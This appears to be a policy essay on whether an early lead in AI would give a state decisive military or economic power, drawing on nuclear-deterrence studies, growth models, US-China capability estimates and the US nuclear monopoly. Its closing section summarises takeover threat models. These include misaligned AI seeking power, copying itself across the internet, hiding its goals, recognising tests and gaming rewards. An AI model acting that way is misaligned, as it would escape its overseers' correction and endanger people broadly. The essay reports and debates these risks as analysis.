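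An army may take a long time to make good use of a new weapon. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on changes in other technologies. Factories had electric dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories around it. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. If AI follows the same timetable, counting from the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s.

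That date now looks too late, or at least too confidently stated. Ding and Dafoe wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and AI, unlike electricity, can draft plans for its own adoption and write training manuals. But AI doesn't make admirals more willing to give up authority, and Generous and colleagues complain that slow procurement and a lack of computing infrastructure keep the best models out of important defence work. The delay is probably shorter than it was for electricity, but I would be surprised if it were zero.

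Even when adoption is slow, some countries can gain more than others. Ding and Dafoe find that armies benefit more from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Before the First World War, Russia roughly kept pace with Britain in submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists, but fell far behind in military electrification. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones, German forces read Russian marching orders, and 100,000 Russians were taken prisoner. On this account, a country with a deep AI industry could gain a large and lasting military advantage even if it wasn't first, but doing so would take decades.

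### Disarming a nuclear state

A state has a secure second strike if it could still fire nuclear weapons after an enemy attacked its arsenal. It could then destroy the attacker's cities without first winning on the battlefield, which is why nuclear powers have been reluctant to attack each other.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could take away the protection of a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He expects the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

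Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that an attacker trying to defeat another state's nuclear deterrent would have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survived. The attacker would also have to overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that this has been impossible so far because of expense rather than physical limits, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s.

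To find submarines, the attacker would need satellites with radar that can detect a moving submarine's wake, though only in certain conditions, and satellites with lasers that can penetrate about 200 metres of water in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar satellites could also track mobile launchers. All of this would have to work around the world at the same moment, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

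Even a very reliable attacker would probably fail to destroy every launcher in a large arsenal. For example, if a rival has 200 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, two launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. The attacker would need to be about 99.95 per cent reliable against each launcher to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all.

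Missile defence could deal with the survivors if it were cheap enough. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defence would have the cheaper weapon if AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, but Pimpale predicts a cut of about tenfold, which would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold cut looks hard to achieve. At the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which Pimpale expects because research and testing account for much of the price of aerospace components.

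The political scientist James Fearon rejects the idea of an AI-enabled disarming strike in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that such a strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligence would have no good way to estimate its chance of success. The defender could make that estimate harder still by using decoys.

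The defender has other options too, and only one or two of them need to work. It could keep its missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces can't follow. It could answer missile defence with missiles that change course unpredictably, or with weapons that aren't missiles at all. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. In the extreme case, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance.

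Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion and have helped it resist American pressure to give them up.

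Fearon responds to the objection that AGI might find a way around all these defences by saying that one can't discuss policy if AGI may do anything the laws of physics allow. Racing for it wouldn't make much sense in that case either, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. Fearon makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which would defeat these defences, but adds that nuclear weapons might not even be among the five worst problems in such a world.

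Fearon's reply is most convincing when the threat is a sudden attack by a state that is a few months ahead. Pimpale's satellites and interceptors would take years to build, in full view of the rival, and several of Fearon's countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. The reply is less convincing if the lead lasts for a decade and the defender still has to pay the old prices. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that do not change, and that the effort to restore deterrence might itself be dangerous. A lead might also weaken deterrence without ending it. A leader that expected to lose two cities instead of fifty would still need an extraordinary reason to attack, but it might take greater risks in a crisis.

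### Cyberattack

A lead of months is most likely to matter in cyberattack, because software can be deployed without first building ships or other physical weapons. For a cyberattack to be decisive, the leader would have to enter many military systems unnoticed, disable them together, and keep them disabled long enough for its other forces to act. Fearon points out that an attack on a rival's command and communications would do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical force or overthrow the rival's government.

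AI models can already find weaknesses in software. Pimpale, who cites Anthropic's model Mythos, thinks an attacker could use such weaknesses to confuse or delay a rival's early-warning system, or to make its operators trust it less, though probably not to hack it outright. Even a short delay could matter, because missiles fired from submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

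A nuclear command system with no connection to outside networks is hard to reach. Fearon recommends isolating such systems more rigorously, using printed tables of random codes, and keeping backup means of communication. A defender with good AI models can also look for weaknesses in its own systems before an enemy does.

Fearon thinks cyberattack might even discourage war slightly if both sides have similar abilities, because neither could be sure its own weapons would work. But he concedes that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's systems while protecting one's own "could greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run". This is the most important concession in the chapter, because a lead in AI might provide exactly this kind of short-lived, one-sided advantage.

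### Mass-produced autonomous weapons

Aschenbrenner also imagines robot factories that multiply rapidly and supply the leader with billions of drones. This requires good robots as well as good AI, and the materials, energy and factories to make weapons on that scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the 2023 version of Ding and Dafoe's paper for the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, a country with more factories might well beat one with slightly better AI.

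Better drones may also help the defender more. An attacker has to cross open ground, where improved sensors and targeting can find it, while the defender can hide, disperse and lay mines. Similarly, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that an attacker using a superb simulation to plan might find the way through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

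An advantage too small to let a state dominate the world could still decide who controls a particular territory. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Given time, a defender can protect its forces by dispersing its launchers, keeping them moving and putting more of its missiles on submarines.

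### Persuasion

A state that leads in AI might not need to fight if it could change what people in other countries believe. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* describes information as the most acute way AGI could transform international security. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time, enough to swing some elections.

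However, to dominate a country in this way, the leader would have to convince most of its people of the same thing and keep rival governments, parties and AI systems from changing their minds. Fearon finds this fanciful and expects more division and distrust instead. That could weaken a rival, particularly an open society, without giving anyone control of it. A defender can restrict foreign platforms, as China does, but a democracy that did so would give up some of its openness.

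### Economic growth

The slowest route is to become so rich that rivals can no longer compete. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year. If two economies started at the same size and one grew at 30 per cent a year while the other grew at 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after a decade.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead would grow like this and when it would fade. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter.

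The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, computing hardware and, in some versions, other capital. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the spread of knowledge narrow the gaps, and a shortage of hardware can limit use.

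In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. The gap then grows without limit if better AI speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion, but it can also grow without one. Let β be how strongly wider use improves AI, and ρ how strongly better AI widens use. Let *a* and *b* be the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own. The leader pulls away if β × ρ is greater than *a* × *b*. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the leader pulls away because 0.81 exceeds 0.04. In another, where AI progress stalls, β × ρ is 0.005 and *a* × *b* is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

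Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen settings and gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The follower caught up in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the head start and on how fast capital adjusted. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

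These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the settings, so they are not forecasts. About five-eighths of the range for AI's effect on its own improvement lies above zero, so roughly 2,500 of the runs had some form of intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. A hundredfold gap appeared in nearly four-fifths of the runs with an intelligence explosion and in about one in twenty of the others. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably.

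Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. A strong package of measures to restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one. Earlier action worked better. It is unclear how a state so much poorer than its rival could impose these measures.

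Sytsma cautions that wealth on this scale would not by itself let the leader coerce anyone. The American economy is hundreds of times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States still can't make North Korea disarm. Wealth would more plausibly get the leader better bargaining terms, by attracting allies and making other countries dependent on its trade and technology. It could also pay for the satellites, interceptors and drones that the military routes require. Even with an intelligence explosion, the runs that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to do so.

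## Whether a lead lasts long enough to use

What the first state to build transformative AI could do with it depends on how long its rivals take to catch up and how much better its AI is until they do. Building missile defences or economic dominance would take years, whereas a cyberattack might take only weeks.

### Being first and being far ahead

Reaching a given level of AI first may not give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. If progress is fairly smooth, an owner of level-30 AI might be able to dominate a rival stuck at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone even one level below.

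The gap in levels is the lead in months multiplied by the number of levels the leader climbs each month. At one level a month, a 15-level gap requires a 15-month lead. A six-month lead would produce the same gap only if progress sped up to two and a half levels a month. A lead can therefore become decisive because it gets longer or because progress gets faster, and the two have different causes.

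The best reply is that some abilities have thresholds. A model either finds the flaw in a piece of software or misses it. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. But with access to Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Crossing a threshold in hacking first gives the leader an opportunity, but it shrinks as rivals repair their software, and they can start the repairs before they have an equally good model.

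Former Pentagon official Colin Kahl and his co-author, Mitre, also worry about slow adoption. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they call the American lead fragile and note that China may be quicker to turn commercial technology into military capability. A country that takes a year longer than its rival to bring AI into its armed forces could lose the whole benefit of a nine-month lead.

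### How far ahead the United States is

The most quoted estimates come from the companies. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast recorded in the summer of 2026. He thought it would be around 18 months if Chinese companies were not training their models on the answers of American ones. His counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, guessed about six months. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution also wrote of a lead of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In May, Anthropic said only that the lead was "at least several months", and hoped it would be 12 to 24 months in 2028 if Washington tightened its policies.

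Independent researchers usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their owners keep on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough measure of China's position. Researchers take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first did as well. The table gives results from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI; *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by Raschka (2026); and *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks.

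| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 4 November 2026 | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
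| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Raschka's two figures are for the same model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did not get worse in November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the date of measurement matters. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in late July. By early November, just before the new weights came out, it was about 195 days behind, although other open models may have been closer by then. Estimates of three months and six months could both have been right in the same autumn.

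The choice of test matters at least as much. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, which may be why open models do worse on private ones. The longer lag in cyber capabilities is especially relevant because hacking is one of the few fields in which a lead of months might be militarily useful. By contrast, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new Kimi beat every American model except Claude Opus 5.5 on a general index. A Stanford study, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

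These comparisons leave out American and Chinese models that the public can't use. American laboratories have stronger models than they sell, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners. Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models closed. Nobody outside the laboratories knows which omission is larger. The unreleased models matter most in a race to transformative AI, because a company could use them for its own research long before selling them.

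The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted Horinger's cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much electricity its computers could use, then combined this with figures for Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

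That site is only one of China's data centres, and two others may be slightly larger. Wang estimates that the United States as a whole has about seven times as much computing power as China. The gap in new chips is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks China's shortage of advanced memory will ease by 2028, but it expects Nvidia's chips by then to do nine times as much computing per unit of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times.

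The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in chips would suggest. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would then be about 21 months behind, if it had the same methods and its stock of chips did not grow. The actual lag looks more like three to nine months. Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference, perhaps by learning from American models or by putting more of their chips into a few big projects.

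Many of those who quote these numbers stand to gain from them. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants Washington to restrict their access to chips and to American models. It can use its figure of six to nine months to persuade customers that its products are better, and its figure of 18 months to persuade officials that the restrictions would work. Moonshot, which has a model to sell, said that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Nvidia would benefit if officials decided that export controls hardly slow China down. Anthropic treats Chinese laboratory leaders' complaints about scarce chips as confirmation that the controls work, but those leaders also want to buy more chips. Epoch AI and Raschka have less obvious reasons to prefer a particular figure, but they can measure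 only what companies release.

### What closes a lead and what widens it

In distillation, a company builds a basic model, sends a better model many questions, and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Chhabra concedes that distillation always leaves the copier somewhat behind and takes a lot of computing power. Baker thinks China's researchers would have very capable models even without distillation. The 18-month figure is hard to assess because it depends on how good those researchers would be at finding other ways forward.

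A leader could stop most distillation by selling its best models to nobody. It would then lose the income that pays for its chips.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would close the gap much faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which could keep out a determined state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and no quick fix would raise them to four or five within a few months. A rival that copies the weights has the finished model, though it still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it. If the rival can steal each new model, the leader is never far ahead for long. Sabotage could also shrink the lead by slowing the leader down.

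Published research and staff who change employers also spread methods. The United States probably gains more from the movement of staff at present. According to Wang, it attracts Chinese researchers with higher pay and more computing power. Released weights help everyone, including the country that is ahead. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi in early December, so American companies could learn from Kimi. If a Chinese company reached transformative AI first and released the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi, China's lead would end that day.

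Chips are easier to control than ideas, but Chinese companies still get access to American ones. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because the export rules cover selling chips but not renting them out. Washington can also narrow the gap itself by allowing chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

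In November 2026, the American government and laboratories moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might now fall as much as nine months behind. If they do, part of the present lead will be the result of policy, which a later government could reverse.

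Advancing the frontier may also be harder than catching up with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that each further improvement requires more computing power and data than the last, while followers already know what works. But the leader's advantages can build on each other. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better methods, which make each chip more useful. Money also helps. Chan compares the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

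AI that does AI research would strengthen this loop. But a leader that sells such AI gives up part of its advantage, because rivals can use it to speed up their own research. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories already do this with American models. The leader would have to keep its best research model to itself to get the full benefit.

### When an intelligence explosion would stretch a lead

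The philosopher Toby Ord examines how fast AI could improve itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a common model in which a system's capability, *A*, grows at a rate of *k* × *A*ʳ. The number *r* says how much a better system helps in making the next one. If two countries follow the same curve six months apart, *r* determines what becomes of the gap between them:

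- If *r* is less than 1, capability grows more slowly than an exponential and the gap becomes relatively smaller. With *r* at one half, and both sides starting from almost nothing, the leader's system is four times as capable as the follower's after one year but only 1.23 times as capable after five.
- If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The leader's system stays better by the same factor for ever.
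- If *r* is greater than 1, capability would become infinite at a definite date. With *r* at 2, the leader's system is 1.25 times as capable two years before that date, twice as capable six months before it and seven times as capable one month before it.

The leader is six months ahead in each case, but how large an advantage that gives depends only on the rate of growth.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and his colleagues have tried to estimate *r*. In their model, as Ord describes it, *A* is the efficiency of AI that can do research as well as people can. Doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. But twice as many researchers do less than twice as much, because they get in each other's way, and ideas become harder to find. If λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, then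 *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential, even with no new chips, if λ is greater than β.

Diminishing returns are a serious obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy, one-time gains that laboratories have already used up, such as removing duplicate text from training data and balancing a model's size against the amount of data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that making AI cheaper to run accelerates research only if it also helps the AI find the next improvement. An AI that costs half as much to run but has no better ideas may be little help to a laboratory that is waiting for an experiment to finish.

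Ord's own objection is that each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, designing better training takes months, and developing new chip-making machines takes decades. Capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds keep shortening fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Davidson and Daniel Eth, in a study for Forethought, considered AI that shortens its own training, but didn't suggest that it could do so indefinitely. Ord thinks it more plausible that progress speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and then levels off.

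Even this milder explosion could widen a lead considerably. Suppose that research becomes ten times as fast once AI does all of it, and that the leader reaches this point six months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the leader is five years ahead, measured at the old pace of research. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's terms, if the old pace was one level a month, the leader might be at level 90 and the rival at level 30.

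Now suppose that progress stops after the equivalent of 20 years because the AI has reached some limit. The leader reaches that limit two years after the speed-up began, and the gap disappears when the rival reaches it six months later. Ord mentions rivals only in passing, to say that self-improvement would widen a gap of a few months and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, but his final phase implies that the gap can close. The leader would have much better AI for about two years before the gap closed, which is long enough for some of the military projects described earlier and too short for others.

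The gap might never close if the two sides reached different limits. Ord lists several possible limits, including chip quality and available training data. A country with ten times as many chips could stay ahead even after its rival had learned all its methods. But theft could close the gap much sooner, since a rival that stole the leader's most advanced model would skip the five years.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that who gains from the loop depends on whether it runs through software or hardware. A software loop can run on chips that a country already has, which favours a laboratory that is slightly ahead. A loop that needs new chips and factories would be slower and would favour the country that builds them fastest.

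A government would struggle to tell in advance which of these futures it was in. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether an explosion will continue, because later rounds may behave differently. He suggests that laboratories report their generation times. Without such evidence, a leader might attack or threaten its rivals because it wrongly believed its advantage was about to become overwhelming, or it might fail to use a real one.

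### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. That is more than five times the longest current estimate of the American lead in AI.

Forecasts of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last varied widely. In 1944 two leaders of American wartime science, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20. He relied partly on American and British control of the best-known sources of uranium, much as advocates of export controls now rely on control of chips. But Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, and the Soviet Union then opened mines in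 Eastern Europe. The CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated this on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested one.

Spying helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without this help. Some information was also public, because in August 1945 the American government published an official account of how it had organised the project and which methods had worked.

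The United States did benefit from its nuclear monopoly. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. The monopoly also made it easier for the United States to promise to defend Western Europe after most American soldiers had gone home. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, Stalin closed the roads and railways but did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason, though he had other reasons to avoid a war.

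The United States failed to get most of what it wanted from the Soviet Union during its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more flexible, but Foreign Minister Molotov joked about it and conceded nothing important. The Soviet government refused an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948. By the time the monopoly ended, the Chinese communists had nearly won their civil war.

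Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The American government never seriously tried this, partly because it had so few bombs: nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

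American leaders also had moral and political reasons for restraint. President Truman told advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women and children. Americans had just finished one war and had little wish to start another. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 also saw less need to hurry than if they had known when the Soviet test would come.

A long lead in nuclear weapons thus gave the United States some influence and protection, but not the power to decide how the rest of the world was arranged. This is some evidence against expecting a few months' lead in AI to give its holder that power. But the United States had only 50 bombs in 1948, and its monopoly ended before it had enough to disarm the Soviet Union. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence about a leader whose factories could build an overwhelming force before its lead ended.

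The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly also needs care because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help design its successor. The American lead in bombs could grow only as fast as people and factories could work. If an intelligence explosion happened, a year of AI research could be worth more than all four years of the monopoly.

An AI model is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was, which hurts the leader. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and needed another four years. Someone who steals an AI model gets the working product and can use it as soon as they have the chips to run it. China is also closer to the leader than the Soviet Union was in 1948, when it had no atomic bombs. Chinese models are already nearly as good as American ones.

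Truman's reluctance might not carry over to AI either. Using the nuclear monopoly would have meant killing millions of people in cities. If AI let a state disable a rival's weapons with few deaths, a government as scrupulous as Truman's might try it, particularly if it thought the opportunity would soon disappear.

The United States learned that its nuclear monopoly had ended because the first Soviet test left physical evidence. Five days after the test, an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from it. Training an AI model produces no fallout, and a country that kept its best model inside a laboratory could catch up without the leader noticing.

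## Whether the builder would control what it built

Every plan for turning AI into national power assumes that the AI will do what the state wants. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters whether the United States or China builds it first, because the AI would decide what happened next and the country that built it would lose along with everyone else.

### The case that every winner loses

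Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put this most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals off those numbers.
2. Training a system to behave well doesn't reliably make it want what its trainers want. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they used their intelligence to invent sweeteners without calories.
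3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need, and no reason to keep people alive.
4. It would win any conflict with them.
5. Engineers get only one attempt. Methods they have tested on systems too weak to take over must work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

None of these premises is about who the builder is. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their conclusion to superintelligence built with something like today's methods and understanding, but they don't think any laboratory is close to having much better methods or understanding.

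The argument is more convincing as a reason for worry than as a proof of doom. Training may well produce unintended goals, but the danger depends on how much they differ from the intended ones. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with diet cola, which has almost no calories, yet most people still have children. The premise that there is only one attempt is also weaker if AI improves gradually, because engineers can then test their methods on a model only slightly less capable than the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that one of those small steps still separates a model that can't take over from one that can, and that nobody can test that step in advance.

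Tegmark made a related argument in October 2024, in reply to Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies. He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that both sides lose a "suicide race" if either finishes it. He considered the race to AGI a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. This claim is less absolute, since the race would become an ordinary arms race if research on control caught up. A government that believed Tegmark would have no reason to race, even if a rival was racing.

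Rendall and colleagues call loss of control the third danger of a race, after being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war. They start from the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. Developers reward a model for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable models often find ways to earn the reward without doing what the developers want. Even perfect behaviour in training reveals little about a model's goals, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour there. Frontier models can also often recognise tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

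On this argument, an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, because it could achieve more of its goal with more resources and would achieve little if people switched it off. States may make this worse, because they will want AI that helps them gain influence over others.

Rendall and colleagues think people could no longer stop an AI once it became superintelligent. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They quote Lukas Gloor, who imagines it sending its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promising to help them dominate the world. People would therefore have to act earlier, but they might not notice the danger in time. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would have good reason to hide its goals.

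Rendall and colleagues describe a serious risk, but not a certain one. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's existence or that it is no threat at all. In the 2023 expert survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043. Fearon doubts that one can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it does not help estimate how large the danger is.

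### How the builder could make a difference

If loss of control is likely but not certain, some builders may be better at avoiding it than others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the risks can be very small if developers make the right choices.

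Amodei sells AI, so he has an interest in believing this, although he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Yudkowsky and Soares make the more fundamental objection that care helps very little if nobody knows what to be careful about.

A builder's caution and skill can affect whether any human stays in control of the AI, and its aims can affect what it does with the AI if it keeps control. Aims matter less when loss of control is more likely. If the chance of losing control is 90 per cent whoever builds the AI, the builder's aims can make a difference only in the other 10 per cent of cases.

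Caution can still matter a good deal to a pessimist. A builder who cut the risk of losing control from 90 to 80 per cent would double the chance of keeping it. But anyone who believed those figures should care much more about whether someone builds a superintelligence than about who does.

Even if the first builder keeps control of its AI, a later builder may not. Suppose one country has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence and another has a 50 per cent chance. If both build one, and the two risks are independent, the chance that neither loses control is 45 per cent, whichever country finishes first. The careful country gains by being first only if it can then stop the careless one, help it be more careful, or defend everyone against its AI. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Rendall and colleagues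 worry that the least cautious developer will determine the outcome. They mention a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Aschenbrenner argues that a long lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe. This argument has the same problem, because the government would have to want to use its lead that way. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

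### How well laboratories can steer their models now

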